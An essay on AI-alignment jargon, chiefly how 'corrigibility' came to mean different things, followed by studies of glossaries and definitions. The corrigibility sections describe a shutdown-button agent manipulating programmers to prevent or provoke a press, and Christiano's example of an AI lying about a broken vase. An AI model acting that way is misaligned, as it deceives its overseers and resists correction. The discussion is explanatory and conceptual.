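In May 2014 Yudkowsky asked on Facebook for help naming a concept. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, suggested "corrigible reasoning", using the dictionary sense of "corrigible", "capable of being corrected". Yudkowsky later remembered coining the word himself, until someone found the thread. The paper that introduced the term came out on 18 October 2014, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2014), but people usually date it to the workshop where it appeared the following January.

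*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls a system corrigible if it cooperates with whatever its makers see as an attempt to correct it. The paper sets four minimum conditions. The system must at least tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should tend to repair broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least tell the programmers about them. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

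Most of the mathematics covers a narrower case, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, and should not try to prevent or cause the press. Any new agents it builds should obey shutdown commands too. Otherwise, it should do its normal work.

Suppose the agent scores 10 points for doing its normal job and a different number for shutting down after its shutdown button is pressed. It can also manipulate its programmers, but it loses 1 point for doing so. The table uses invented numbers to show its expected score for three different shutdown rewards.

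| What the agent does | Chance of a press | Reward of 2 | Reward of 10 | Reward of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works normally | 50% | 6.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| Persuades people not to press | 10% | 8.3 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| Provokes people into pressing | 90% | 2.7 | 9.9 | 18.9 |

With a reward of 2, the agent does best by protecting itself from the button. With a reward of 20, it does best by provoking people, perhaps by deliberately causing harm. Only the middle reward makes honest work the best choice, because the agent then gets as much reward for shutting down as for carrying on. Soares and colleagues prove general versions of the two failures and suggest this kind of balance for the simple case, but they know of no design that meets all their requirements.

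The balanced agent is indifferent to its button. This property is precise, but it doesn't meet the paper's own minimum conditions for corrigibility. If the button breaks, the agent has no reason to repair it, because doing so takes effort and gains it nothing. The paper therefore used one name for both a broad idea and a narrow piece of mathematics. It acknowledged this openly, stating that "we are not yet sure what corrigible behavior entails".

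### How the meanings multiplied

The definition of corrigibility that most people now find on LessWrong came from Arbital. LessWrong's wiki page defines a corrigible agent as one that doesn't interfere with what people would intuitively see as attempts to correct it. An agent that would rebuild a destroyed shutdown button has "a stronger form of corrigibility". The page leaves this form out of the main definition because people might prefer an AI to be passive about its own shutdown.

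Suppose a cleaner accidentally unplugs an AI's shutdown button and the AI notices. The 2015 conditions for corrigibility require the AI to fix the button or at least tell someone, but the wiki's main definition allows it to keep quiet and still be corrigible. Someone testing a real system therefore can't tell from the word "corrigible" alone which behaviour to look for.

By contrast, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano used the word "corrigible" in 2017 "in the broadest possible sense". According to an older version of the Alignment Forum's wiki page on the term, he wanted a corrigible AI to help its users find out whether they had built the right AI, correct their mistakes and make better decisions, and to keep them informed and in control of their resources.

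Christiano also argued that a sufficiently corrigible agent would tend to become more corrigible over time, so designers would not have to get everything exactly right at the start. This is plausible for an AI that wants to keep its users in control, since it would have a reason to report its own flaws, but it doesn't follow for an AI that is merely indifferent to whether its shutdown button is pressed. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, by contrast, calls corrigibility "an unnatural property to build into an agent". The two sides partly disagree about how minds work, but they are also describing different properties.

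The next shift came from Yudkowsky's *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* (2022), which challenged readers to list principles for building an AI that could carry out one limited task without destroying the world. The "tag" in the title is an instalment of an online novel that Yudkowsky was co-writing. A commenter had to explain that Yudkowsky was not asking readers to rewrite LessWrong's corrigibility tag.

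Yudkowsky counted among these principles "low impact", or avoiding large side effects, and Jessica Taylor's "quantilization", in which an AI picks at random from a top share of its possible actions instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. Notes on the wiki page place both ideas under methods for building limited AI. According to one note, choosing from the top 0.1 percent of actions "ought to go there, not under Corrigibility". Yudkowsky's 2022 sense of corrigibility therefore covers methods that the wiki page excludes.

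Christiano replied to the challenge by warning, "I suspect I may be using the term a bit differently from you", and said readers could substitute another word. He then explained the idea with a housecleaning AI that breaks a valuable vase. It could admit what happened, quietly sweep up the pieces, clumsily try to hide the evidence, or buy an identical vase and lie about it without ever being caught. The owner would rate the first three responses in descending order, but would rate the last one highest of all because the lie worked.

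Christiano calls the honest behaviour corrigible and the successful deception incorrigible. He sees a natural gap between them because half-hearted deception gets caught and earns a bad rating. Another participant said this gave them a better sense of why corrigibility might be natural than anything else they had read. The discussion worked despite the ambiguous word because Christiano admitted the ambiguity and then described behaviour. Someone else was less satisfied and doubted that Yudkowsky's "corrigibility" referred to a single coherent concept.

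The following year, brook (2023), in *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled*, wrote that people in AI alignment used "corrigible" in many different ways, and they still do. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, goals are corrigible if they "allow changes requested through designated channels". Max Harms, who proposed in 2024 that corrigibility should be an AI's only target, means something much more active. In the summary of Robert Wiblin's interview with Harms, a corrigible agent obeys the people in charge, avoids large effects and reports problems without being asked. The post *why corrigibility matters if it matters at all* uses the dictionary meaning, which covers anyone who can be corrected, including a smoker whose mother tells them to stop.

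| Source | What is corrigible? | Must it report a broken button? |
|---|---|---|
| Soares and colleagues, 2015 | An AI that tolerates or assists correction | Yes, or repair it |
| LessWrong's wiki page, from Arbital | An AI that doesn't interfere with correction | No |
| Christiano, 2017 | An AI that helps people stay informed and in control | Yes, by implication |
| Yudkowsky, 2022 | An AI that does a limited task safely | Unclear |
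| Harms, 2024 or later | An obedient, cautious AI that volunteers bad news | Yes |
| *Corrigibility Transformation*, 2026 | A goal that allows changes through set channels | No |

The definitions do share a core, since nobody in the table would call an AI corrigible if it fought its programmers' attempts to change it. That is often enough for public argument. In *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander answered a critic who apparently thought that AI safety advocates had invented the worry after the fact. He linked to the wiki entry, which he dated to 2015, and defined corrigibility as a tendency to let humans change an AI's values. His point holds under every definition in the table except perhaps Yudkowsky's, which covers much more.

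The differences cause more trouble in technical work. In a 2019 paper, the independent researcher Koen Holtman proved that a design met six conditions, five of them from the 2015 paper. He assumed readers would take "corrigibility" to mean those conditions. Two years later, Yudkowsky and the researcher Alex Turner saw the abstract and thought it made enormous claims. Turner objected that Holtman had used "corrigible" to mean "a formal property that might correspond to corrigible behavior in certain situations".

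Turner himself wrote "POWER" in capitals for a quantity defined in mathematics and "power" for the everyday idea. Holtman thought that this departed too far from normal mathematical writing. By then he had given up on the word, and used it in his technical papers only as a keyword when discussing related work. Better terminology would not have ended the whole dispute, because part of it concerned the design. Turner doubted that anyone knew how to make an advanced AI tell a person pressing the button from a rock falling on it.

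### The wiki's record of the disagreement

For a while, the wiki page on "corrigibility" listed two senses of the word. The page's history on the Alignment Forum begins with a short definition by Ben Pace, a member of the LessWrong team, in July 2020. In November 2023, Seth Herd added a passage explaining that people also used the word more broadly, with Christiano's list as the example.

As of a March 2025 edit, the main text of LessWrong's *Corrigibility* page no longer has that passage. It has the much longer Arbital text, which explains the technical problem well but doesn't mention the broader sense. The posts listed under the definition still include work by Christiano and by Harms. A reader who learns the word from the top of the page and then opens those posts will find it used with a different meaning, without warning.

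This is an odd result for an import that was supposed to improve the wiki, and one sentence would fix it. It also weakens the wiki as evidence of what people mean. Alexander could fairly cite the page to show that an idea was old, but it isn't evidence that the community agreed on a definition.

### Inner alignment

Engineers usually train a machine-learning system by scoring its behaviour and adjusting it until it scores well, rather than by writing a goal into it. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and four co-authors asked what would happen if the trained system was itself an optimizer, searching through possible actions for the ones that best served some goal. They called such a system a *mesa-optimizer*, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". *Inner alignment* was the problem of making its goal match the one it was trained on, and *outer alignment* was the problem of choosing a training goal that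 matched what people wanted.

People often shorten this to "making an AI pursue the goal it was trained for", which drops the requirement that the AI be an optimizer. For example, a game-playing AI might be rewarded for reaching a coin that always lies at the far right of its training levels. When the designers move the coin, the AI runs straight past it to the right-hand wall.

This is plainly a failure of inner alignment by the short version, but by the 2019 definition it depends on how the AI works inside. If the AI plans routes towards the wall, it is a mesa-optimizer with the wrong goal. If it has only picked up a habit of moving right, it isn't a mesa-optimizer, and the term "inner alignment" doesn't apply. Someone watching the game may be unable to tell which is true.

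In November 2020, Hubinger published a clarification that reserved "inner alignment" for mesa-optimizers and used *objective robustness* for the wider question of whether a system's apparent goal still fits the training goal in new situations. The AI that misses the coin fails at objective robustness, regardless of how it works inside. The change was sensible, but it added another piece of jargon, and people who already used "inner alignment" for the wider problem had little reason to stop.

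In 2022 someone was still asking "Inner alignment: what are we pointing at?" in the title of a post that LessWrong files under terminology, though one title can't show how widespread the confusion was. The coin example shows all three faults at once. "Inner alignment" has a strict and a loose sense, and the short version makes them easy to confuse. The same behaviour is also called "goal misgeneralization", and some older posts call mesa-optimizers "optimization daemons".

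The 2019 paper also added to the confusion over "corrigible". Hubinger and his colleagues called a mesa-optimizer "corrigibly aligned" if its goal was, roughly, to pursue whatever it understood the training goal to be. This definition is somewhat related to accepting correction, but it doesn't cover whether the system would let anyone switch it off.

### Askell's case against new terms

Two years before the inner alignment paper, the philosopher Amanda Askell described this kind of trouble in *Against jargon* (2017). Askell accepts that new terms, such as "Pareto efficient" in economics, are useful when an idea is important, fairly well defined and slow to explain. She uses "jargon" only for a term whose drawbacks outweigh its benefits in a given setting. "Equitable relief" could be a useful term between lawyers but jargon in a politician's speech to voters. LessWrong's jargon list uses the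 word without implying criticism, so "jargon" itself has more than one meaning in this debate.

Askell lists six drawbacks of jargon. Three concern outsiders, and the others apply even when everyone in the conversation belongs to the group. A name can make a vague concept feel precise and shared, so people talk past one another. It can also make an idea seem more important than it is, because people assume that anything with a name must be worth naming.

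The remaining problem is that a term can act like a patent, giving the person who coined it credit for common sense. Askell imagines someone coining the word "glopping" for debating an issue while one of the people involved feels emotional or defensive. Everyone already knew that this was often a bad idea, but once it has a name, "avoid glopping" sounds like a discovery, and people feel they should mention glopping whenever they give the old advice.

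The warning about vagueness fits "corrigibility" well, because researchers used the word for years before some of them noticed that they meant different things by it. Askell advises people to define a term in plain English and admit any remaining imprecision before introducing it. Soares and colleagues did both in their paper, but others took up the word without the admission. Askell's advice is therefore good but not enough.

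The patent argument fits less well. Anyone might ask whether a machine will let people correct it, but working out why a goal-seeking machine might refuse, and why simple fixes fail, took real effort. There was still some competition over credit. In the 2022 challenge, Yudkowsky claimed to have invented every principle of this kind except quantilization and myopia (roughly, not planning far ahead). He also said that ideas like "low impact" were easy to propose and harder to solve, which is a good reason not to give too much credit for coining a name.

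### Common and expert jargon

Raymond Arnold answered, also in 2017, that different terms should be held to different standards. His model was the card game Magic: The Gathering, whose designers try to limit how much a new player has to learn. They keep the cards that beginners are most likely to own fairly simple. They also replace long rules with keywords such as "Trample", which lets a large creature hit the opposing player with any damage not needed to kill the creatures blocking it. A player has to learn the word only once, and the picture of a trampling animal makes it easier to remember.

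In Arnold's scheme, common jargon is for ideas that ordinary people might use without learning a larger theory. Whoever coins such a term should take great care to make it memorable and hard for outsiders to misread. Expert jargon is useful only to people who are learning a whole body of theory, so precision matters more than accessibility.

The scheme works well for a term that only experts continue to use, such as "mesa-optimizer", which is easy to recognize as jargon. "Corrigibility" also began as expert jargon, but Alexander now uses it to explain AI risk to general readers. A researcher can't know in advance which terms will spread beyond experts.

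One reader of Arnold's post gave "gaslighting" as an example of a precise word that had become broad and less useful. Another suggested that words of blame broaden because people want to use them against whatever they dislike, without having to show that it is bad. The same could happen to words of praise such as "corrigible", which is praise at least to anyone trying to show that an AI design is safe. Geologists' terms, such as "shale", hardly change meaning. A commenter thought this might be because rocks don't stir up strong feelings, because geologists learn their vocabulary in formal training, or because they can define it physically.

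Someone proposed that writers link to a definition when they first use a term. The reply was that "no one ever clicks on the damn links". People who think they know what a word means have no reason to look it up.

### The case for coining more words

The fullest defence of new terms came in 2023 from Duncan Sabien, a former instructor at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs reasoning workshops. He builds on the Sapir-Whorf hypothesis, the idea that people's language influences how they perceive and sort their experience. Someone who has the words "whisper", "murmur", "mumble" and "mutter" finds it easier to keep noticing the differences between them, and a community without those words might stop noticing them.

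Words also make discoveries easy to share. If three friends each discover a useful distinction and teach it to the other two, each ends up with three. Sabien estimates that this takes each friend about as much effort as making one and a half discoveries, because learning an idea from someone else is much quicker than finding it alone.

Practicing unfamiliar language can also change what a person notices. Sabien spent four or five hours learning Nonviolent Communication, a method that asks people to separate their feelings from their theories about others. It doesn't allow "You betrayed me" because this mixes a feeling with a claim about what the other person did. The approved alternatives felt clumsy at first, but Sabien gradually began to hear something slightly untrue in "You betrayed me", and still did after mostly giving up the method.

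Sabien answers the objection that people can't keep learning new words by arguing that a word takes almost no effort to learn when it fits a distinction the learner already half sees. Words feel like a burden, Sabien says, when other people force them on us. Scott Alexander makes a related case for *concept handles*, short and catchy names for complicated ideas, such as Yudkowsky's "belief in belief". A good name lets many people think about and discuss something they had vaguely sensed but couldn't put into words.

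Malcolm Ocean, a LessWrong member, argued in 2016 that some names ought to sound strange. His example was the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's "System 1" and "System 2", roughly fast automatic thinking and slow deliberate thinking. If Kahneman had called them "emotional" and "rational" thinking, readers would have assumed that they already understood the terms, and would have fixed on one difference among several. Because the numbers don't describe either kind of thinking, readers have to learn what the terms mean. A commenter gave "superrationality" as an example of a name that misleads by seeming to explain itself. Douglas Hofstadter uses it for cooperating because you expect others who reason as you do to make the same choice, but anyone who hasn't met the term will probably take it to mean being very rational.

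One reader disliked the term "System 1" and compared it to a programmer naming a new type of data "Object1", about the least memorable name possible.

The alignment cases support Ocean up to a point. Newcomers may guess at the meaning of "inner alignment" because both words are familiar, but they will know that they need to look up "mesa-optimizer". However, a strange name can't prevent disagreements like the one about corrigibility, in which specialists who had thought hard about the subject stretched the word to fit their own theories.

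"Corrigibility" also shows a weak point in Sabien's argument. The word caught on easily, as Sabien would predict of a word that fits something people already half see, but different people had half seen different things. A term's quick adoption is therefore poor evidence that everyone who uses it means the same thing by it.

Even so, the cases give Sabien some strong support, because the solution to bad jargon in both was more jargon, used more carefully. Holtman and Turner needed different words for a proven property and an intuitive ideal. Hubinger dealt with the confusion over inner alignment by adding the term "objective robustness".

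Some of the best objections to Sabien's essay came from people who liked it. One reader, Logan, was worried about how new words affect thinking, not about running out of room for them. If Logan learned that "doobockle" means a certain way of being wrong about one's own preferences, Logan would easily spot doobockle everywhere but find it much harder to look at preferences afresh. Another commenter reported that a post dividing curiosity into "open" and "active" kinds had spoiled their thinking about curiosity for a month, and that they had to stop thinking about the subject until the categories faded.

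A third reader pointed out that once a community has a popular term, it becomes very hard to name related ideas. This fits what happened to "corrigibility". Researchers could have given separate names to Christiano's helpful AI and the AI that ignores its button, but it was easier to keep using one familiar word for both.

### Words that belong to a smaller group

Some terms used on LessWrong come from other groups. One member, who had been reading since before the site had its present name, didn't recognize a term in a discussion and learned that it was "CFAR jargon". The member objected that people shouldn't assume everyone on LessWrong has been to a CFAR workshop or knows the vocabulary, though it would have been different if CFAR had a public wiki.

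One good point in the complaint was that a reader who doesn't recognise a term can't tell whether it comes from CFAR or an academic field, or whether the writer made it up, so they don't know why a web search finds nothing.

The other person in the exchange lived in Berlin and had never been to CFAR, but had still picked up the term and could link to a LessWrong post that explained it. The term had a public definition, so the problem was that the writer hadn't linked to it. The writer promised to think about linking in future. Yudkowsky had linked terms so heavily in the Sequences that people joked about it, and the member who complained thought the links had made the Sequences much easier to read.

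In August 2022 CFAR published a "Jargon Dictionary" as an appendix, which makes its vocabulary easier to look up. LessWrong's terminology page lists it. Nine days after it was published, a LessWrong member posted a request that applies to even smaller groups: "Please (re)explain your personal jargon".

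## Does the vocabulary keep newcomers out, and do definitions help?

In April 2009, while volunteers were still filling the first wiki, someone who had read Overcoming Bias and LessWrong for about a year explained why they had hardly posted. They said the group felt "cliquey", with "a lot of in-phrases and technical jargon floating around", and that they had tried to interest a few friends in the group with little success. The comment appeared under *Of Gender and Rationality*, a post about why so few women took part.

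In this early complaint, the reader blamed both the vocabulary and the way several people at once would take apart any mistaken comment, which felt like a personal attack to anyone who wasn't used to it. The reader suggested a beginners' section, perhaps modelled on the Simple English Wikipedia.

Another member replied that the jargon "is a feature, not a bug". The member argued that if people spend a day on Newcomb's problem and still have no quicker way to describe similar situations, they have probably wasted the day. But the member called the effect on newcomers a bug and hoped the wiki would fix it.

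The member's example was a government dealing with hostage-takers. Saying that the government should "one-box" means that it should consider not only the hostages it could free today but also how its way of making decisions will affect people who try to predict it. A newer member knew Newcomb's problem but hadn't understood "one-box" this way, and had assumed that the puzzle mattered only when the predictor was perfect. Looking up the term would not have helped, because the jargon list defines it only as a choice in the puzzle.

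The newer member spent half their time on the site translating its terms into ordinary language. They thought this was worth doing and saw "no harm in typing four words instead of one". Someone who thinks of Omega only as "Omega" may make no further connections. Thinking of it as someone who always guesses correctly had reminded this member of omniscience, and then of how many Christians see God. That connection would be useful when discussing the puzzle with a Christian.

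Members also disagreed about links. One was intimidated by posts that linked to an older article in every other sentence. They felt that if they wrote something without many references, someone would tell them that three old posts had already covered the point and that they should do some reading. Another enjoyed the links and thought they made the site easier for newcomers, who could follow one whenever a sentence seemed to skip a step.

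### A request for one big dictionary

In 2024, shortly before the automatic glossary launched, a newcomer asked for one big dictionary of LessWrong's terms. One person pointed to the "Concepts" link in the site's side panel, and another guessed that the newcomer hadn't seen the Sequences. A member of the team said the automatic glossary was coming and that they expected it to be "a game changer for how people can relate to the site". Someone else later found a glossary for the book version of the Sequences "by mistake", remembered the question and posted the link.

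Nobody seems to have mentioned the jargon list, which David Gerard had rewritten in 2011 to give beginners "a single-point info list", as Gerard described it on LessWrong. The site already had several resources that partly met the request, but the newcomer had apparently found none of them, and the people answering knew of only one or two each.

### Complaints from the Effective Altruism Forum

Many of the longer complaints about jargon come from the EA Forum. Its community overlaps with LessWrong's and uses some of the same words, but it also has its own vocabulary and many members who are mainly interested in global poverty or animal welfare, so these complaints are only indirect evidence about LessWrong.

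In early 2023, a non-native English speaker who had studied at university in English published *the writing style here is bad*. The writer ran a forum discussion through Text Inspector, a website that measures how complex a text is. They expected technical language in discussions of AI safety, so they chose a thread they thought should be open to everyone, about the philosopher Nick Bostrom's apology for an old email. They concluded, "There's a whole lot of syllables right there." They admitted that analysing a range of posts would have been much better, but said they were too lazy to do it. The test covered only one thread and no other site for comparison, so it is weak evidence about the forum as a whole.

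The complaint was also mostly about long words and an academic style, which a glossary can't fix. One commenter agreed with the writer and urged native speakers to stop showing off their vocabulary. Another then listed words in that comment that might trouble a non-native reader, including "inhibit" and "subtlety", which no list of community jargon would include.

Non-native speakers did not all agree. One liked the forum's nuanced style and worried that pressure to simplify would lead to a "more Twitter-like culture". A different commenter quoted a very long sentence by John Stuart Mill as a joy to read, but two non-native speakers replied that they had found it hard, and one of them had skipped it.

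In 2025, people were still linking to Robert Wiblin's 2020 presentation, *When you shouldn’t use EA jargon and how to avoid it*. In a November 2021 post, a member who attended student group meetings argued that newcomers often nod along because they don't want to admit they are confused. The member met more disagreement when avoiding jargon, and took this as a good sign because the disagreements had been there all along. The member also found that asking "what exactly do you mean when you say longtermism?" rarely wasted much meeting time and seemed to make others more willing to ask questions.

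According to a December 2021 post, newcomers from outside science and technology sometimes misuse words such as "updating" or "outside view" (judging a case by how similar cases turned out) in an effort to be heard, and experienced members then decide that talking to them isn't worth the time. The writer had a similar experience as an American child at school in France, where people patronised or ignored her because her French was halting. If she is right about the forum, a newcomer who has half learned a term may be worse off than one who sticks to plain English.

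Explaining terms can also put newcomers off. In 2020 a member described an event where someone explained a very common economic concept to a newcomer with a background in economics, and said that it came from effective altruism. The newcomer found this strange and off-putting. A commenter added that people may take an unrequested explanation as a sign that they don't seem to belong, and may wonder whether they would have received it if they were white, male or younger.

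Some testimony also favours glossaries. In *acronyms and abbreviations*, Grills collected the shorthand used in effective altruism, down to "~" for "roughly". One reader thanked Grills and said they gave the list to everyone who joined their team. This shows what a manager thinks new staff need, but not whether the staff found the list useful.

### Jargon as a filter

The user who had been glad to spend their early days on LessWrong following links also gave the fullest argument for leaving some jargon unexplained. They accepted that short explanations help people get the gist of an idea, but feared that many would mistake the gist for understanding. They said physicists have this problem because popular accounts lead some readers to think they can debate experts. LessWrong terms tend to stand for complicated concepts, which may depend on others. The user therefore wanted people to be "a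 little intimidated by the jargon before they reply to posts". They cautioned that this was the opinion of someone very new to the site.

The team member working on the glossary agreed that the concern was important but wasn't sure how to address it. One idea was to put links to good posts inside the pop-up definitions, so that readers could get a quick answer and then read more.

In an older discussion, a reader without much mathematics said that difficult posts gave them a reason to learn more, although they had to look up every symbol. They asked for more technical posts, with difficulty ratings and more links. As an example, they linked the parts of the formula "If P(Y|X) ≈ 1, then P(X∧Y) ≈ P(X)", which means that if Y is almost certain given X, then X and Y together are almost as likely as X alone. The links included one for the word "If", and someone replied that a person who didn't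 know what "if" meant probably wasn't ready for advanced rationality.

One EA Forum member said that conveying an idea accurately to a few people can be better than conveying an oversimplified version to many, and that this was why people had a forum instead of shouting at passers-by in the street. Another member, in a post that mostly criticised dense writing, conceded that assuming some shared knowledge may keep trolls away.

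A different defence is that jargon doesn't put many people off. A LessWrong member wrote in 2010 that they hardly knew the site's vocabulary, or were happy to ignore it, when they posted their first two comments, which corrected mistakes about their own profession. They thought that inward-looking discussions discouraged newcomers more than jargon did, and that posts with a concrete question, such as "What is your most valuable skill?", were a better way to draw people in. They accepted that the site's high standards might also discourage people, but wanted those standards to be even higher.

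Jargon is a poor way to select who replies to a technical post, because it mainly tests whether people are willing to learn a vocabulary. It is still reasonable to want them to read the background first. The member who corrected mistakes in 2010 had valuable knowledge but didn't know the vocabulary. It has also become much easier to use the vocabulary without understanding the subject, now that a chatbot can write fluent LessWrong prose for anyone who asks. Moderators review each newcomer's first contribution, so the site doesn't need difficult words to keep bad contributions out.

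### The people who left

Nearly all of this testimony comes from people who stayed long enough to write something. The closest thing to evidence about those who left because they couldn't follow a post is the 2009 reader's account of friends who weren't interested, and the reader was guessing at the friends' reasons.

Members' opinions of a site's jargon do not show how many newcomers left because of it. Suppose 1,000 people visit a site for the first time and 600 dislike its jargon. Of those 600, 540 leave and 60 stay. Of the other 400, 200 leave for unrelated reasons and 200 stay. Only 60 of the 260 new members, or 23 percent, dislike the jargon, although 60 percent of the visitors did. Another site could have the same mix of opinions among its members if 23 percent of its visitors disliked the jargon and none left because of it.

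One EA Forum commenter ran polls on social media, and the people who answered consistently preferred more jargon to less. But the commenter acknowledged that these people already followed the commenter's posts.

A survey could help if it reached people who read the site without posting, but would still miss those who had stopped reading. Figures from LessWrong on why its readers don't post are hard to find. Experiments avoid part of this problem because researchers can choose who sees the jargon and question everyone who took part.

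### Ten technical terms in three sentences

In *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication*, Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019) tested almost exactly the kind of help that LessWrong offers. They recruited 650 American adults from an online panel to read three paragraphs, about self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of living tissue. About half saw versions with ten technical terms in each three-sentence paragraph, and the others saw the same information in plainer words. In the technical version, for example, a surgical robot worked through "motion scaling and tremor reduction", while in the plainer version its programming made its movements "more precise and less shaky".

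The researchers also offered definitions to about half the participants, who could hover over an underlined term to see the wording from the plain version.

After each paragraph, participants rated how easy it had been to read on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.57 with jargon and 5.27 without it. The gap is about 0.7 of a standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary), which is fairly large for an experiment of this kind. Jargon accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in the ratings. Offering definitions accounted for about 0.05 percent and did not reduce the effect of the jargon.

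Hillary Shulman and the same colleagues reported further results from these participants in *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* (2020). People who had read the jargon identified less with the scientific community and reported less interest in science and less understanding of it. Again, definitions did not remove these effects. In Ohio State University's *The use of jargon kills people’s interest in science, politics* (2020), Shulman said that difficult words signal to readers that they don't belong, and that defining the words comes too late. She thought jargon was fine for scientific audiences.

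This closely fits the 2009 complaint about cliques, but it is one experiment, reported in two papers, and it does not show that definitions are useless. The researchers didn't test whether people understood the paragraphs. They measured ease partly with the statement "A lot of the terms felt familiar to me", and a definition can make a strange word clear without making it familiar. Participants could also ignore the definitions, and people who are paid to finish a survey have less reason to look up "tremor reduction" than people who have chosen to read about surgical robots.

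The effects on attitudes were also smaller than the headline about jargon killing people's interest might suggest. Bullock and colleagues estimated that plain language, by making the text easier to read and so reducing readers' urge to argue with it, lowered the perceived risk of the technologies by 0.11 points and raised support for them by 0.08, both on 7-point scales. Later work suggests that terms for research methods may do less harm than other kinds of jargon.

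### When jargon impresses people

Jargon can also make a bad explanation more appealing. The psychologists Francisco Cruz and Tania Lombrozo studied this in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (2025). According to Rogers and Shulman's *Scientific jargon can be ‘satisfying’ — but misleading* (2025), nearly 6,700 people rated explanations of scientific phenomena in nine online experiments. Some explanations were complete and others were circular, and each kind came in plain language or with jargon.

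Cruz and Lombrozo found that jargon made explanations harder to understand but more satisfying, because people assumed that the technical words filled the gaps. To take an invented example, "bread rises because the dough gets bigger" only repeats what it is meant to explain. "Bread rises because of volumetric expansion of the dough matrix" has the same flaw, but it is harder to notice. When people first tried to explain a phenomenon themselves, they were less impressed by poor explanations with jargon, and they more accurately judged their own ability to explain it.

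Jargon might therefore lead some newcomers to LessWrong to decide that the site isn't for them. Others may stay because the posts sound deep, and may nod along as the EA Forum member described. If success were measured by how many newcomers stay, this second group would count as a success. A definition could help these readers see how little a term adds, but only if it is clear.

### Definitions inside a difficult paper

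Andrew Head and colleagues tested ScholarPhi, a tool that shows definitions of terms and symbols inside scientific papers, on readers more like LessWrong's. All 27 participants in their study, *Augmenting Scientific Papers with Just-in-Time, Position-Sensitive Definitions of Terms and Symbols* (2020), had read machine-learning papers before, and 18 were doctoral students.

Everyone answered three questions about the same paper on language processing, with up to four minutes for each. They answered one with an ordinary PDF reader, one with the full tool, and one with a simpler version that highlighted every sentence containing a chosen term. The researchers rotated which tool went with which question so that no tool always had the easiest one.

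People answered about 45 seconds faster with the full tool than with the ordinary reader, but they were no more likely to be right. They also looked at 25 percentage points less of the paper and rated the task 1.7 points easier on a 5-point scale.

This is largely due to one question, which asked for every meaning of the letter *T*. The paper used *T* inconsistently and didn't always define it. ScholarPhi's list of definitions was incomplete, but readers assumed it was complete, and almost all of them got the answer wrong. On the other two questions, they did better with the tool than without it.

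LessWrong has the same weakness with words such as "corrigibility". ScholarPhi partly addresses this by showing the last definition before the reader's place in the paper, which helps when a symbol changes meaning halfway through. But a wiki-tag's hover preview shows the same text on every post.

After the questions, participants spent 15 to 20 minutes reading the paper as they liked. All but one opened a pop-up definition of a term, and the typical reader opened five for terms and ten for symbols. The tool's least used feature was a conventional glossary at the front of the paper. Only six people looked at it for ten seconds or more, though two of them studied it for several minutes. Some turned to it when a pop-up didn't tell them enough. This is good evidence for putting definitions where readers need them, as the automatic glossary does. It also suggests that one big dictionary would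 get much less use than the newcomer of 2024 might have expected.

The definitions in this study were better than a machine could then produce. The researchers picked them out of the paper by hand so that they could judge the tool's design separately from its software's accuracy. In early tests, a program for recognising definitions of terms and symbols had found only 6 percent of those in this paper. Language models have improved much since then, but the study already tested good definitions, apart from one accidental exception that misled people.

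### A glossary that knows its reader

*Personalized Real-time Jargon Support for Online Meetings* (Song, Au and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-week study in which 16 professionals at a technology company noted every unfamiliar term they met in meetings, 123 in all. In 46 percent of cases they waited for an explanation, which was the least helpful response. Interrupting to ask was the most helpful, with an average rating of 4.5 out of 5, but they did it only 5 percent of the time because they couldn't find the right moment or didn't want to seem rude. More than a third of the terms came from the person's own field, so unfamiliar terms were not only a problem for outsiders.

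The team then built ParseJargon, which uses a language model to define terms while someone is speaking. Seven employees with different backgrounds each recorded a presentation and watched the other six. They saw two without a glossary, two with a glossary that was the same for everyone, and two with a glossary that left out terms the viewer probably knew, based on a sentence the viewer had written about their education and work. Afterwards they rated the experience and wrote a main point and a question, which the presenters graded without knowing who had written them.

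| Average score, from 1 to 5 | No glossary | Same glossary for all | Personalised glossary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer's confidence in understanding | 3.07 | 3.79 | 4.29 |
| Viewer's engagement | 3.93 | 3.64 | 4.29 |
| Relevance of viewer's answers, graded by presenter | 3.64 | 4.43 | 4.39 |
| Depth of viewer's answers, graded by presenter | 3.25 | 3.68 | 4.04 |

Both glossaries made people's answers more relevant by about the same amount. The personalised one improved the depth of their answers and how they felt more than the general one did. The general glossary defined about 23 terms per presentation, but viewers found fewer than half of them helpful, and engagement fell. One person called it "offensive" because they felt treated as if they knew nothing, a complaint very close to the EA Forum commenter's worry about unrequested explanations.

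The personalised glossary defined about ten terms, and viewers found 78 percent of them helpful. But it gave them an average of 7.6 helpful terms, compared with 10.3 from the general glossary. People seem to have preferred fewer definitions with less clutter. The filter also depended on what viewers said about themselves, so one mathematician who had founded a startup but didn't mention it got definitions of business terms they already knew.

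The study had only seven participants, all from one company, so these numbers are very uncertain. The statistical tests used 14 viewings for each kind of glossary, but each person supplied two of them, so the viewings were not independent. Still, the study supports Arnold's hope that a later version of LessWrong's glossary would adjust to the reader. The drop in engagement may matter less on LessWrong, where a definition stays hidden until the reader asks for it. ParseJargon displayed its definitions whether or not anyone wanted them, and viewers couldn't pause the recordings to read them.

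Song and colleagues later tried the tool in a real meeting of ten people. Its ratings were mostly good, but two people found that it chose the wrong terms. The team also warned that a model can misread a company's private abbreviations, for instance by expanding "TSU" to "Texas Southern University" when it meant "Technology Strategy Unit". A model could also misread a term that a LessWrong author coined recently.

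### What a test on LessWrong would have to measure

None of these experiments used LessWrong's readers, posts or definitions. The American panel had no particular reason to care about surgical robots, while most people who open a LessWrong post have chosen to read it. ScholarPhi's readers had a deadline and questions to answer. ParseJargon's viewers were listening to colleagues and may have cared what those colleagues thought of them.

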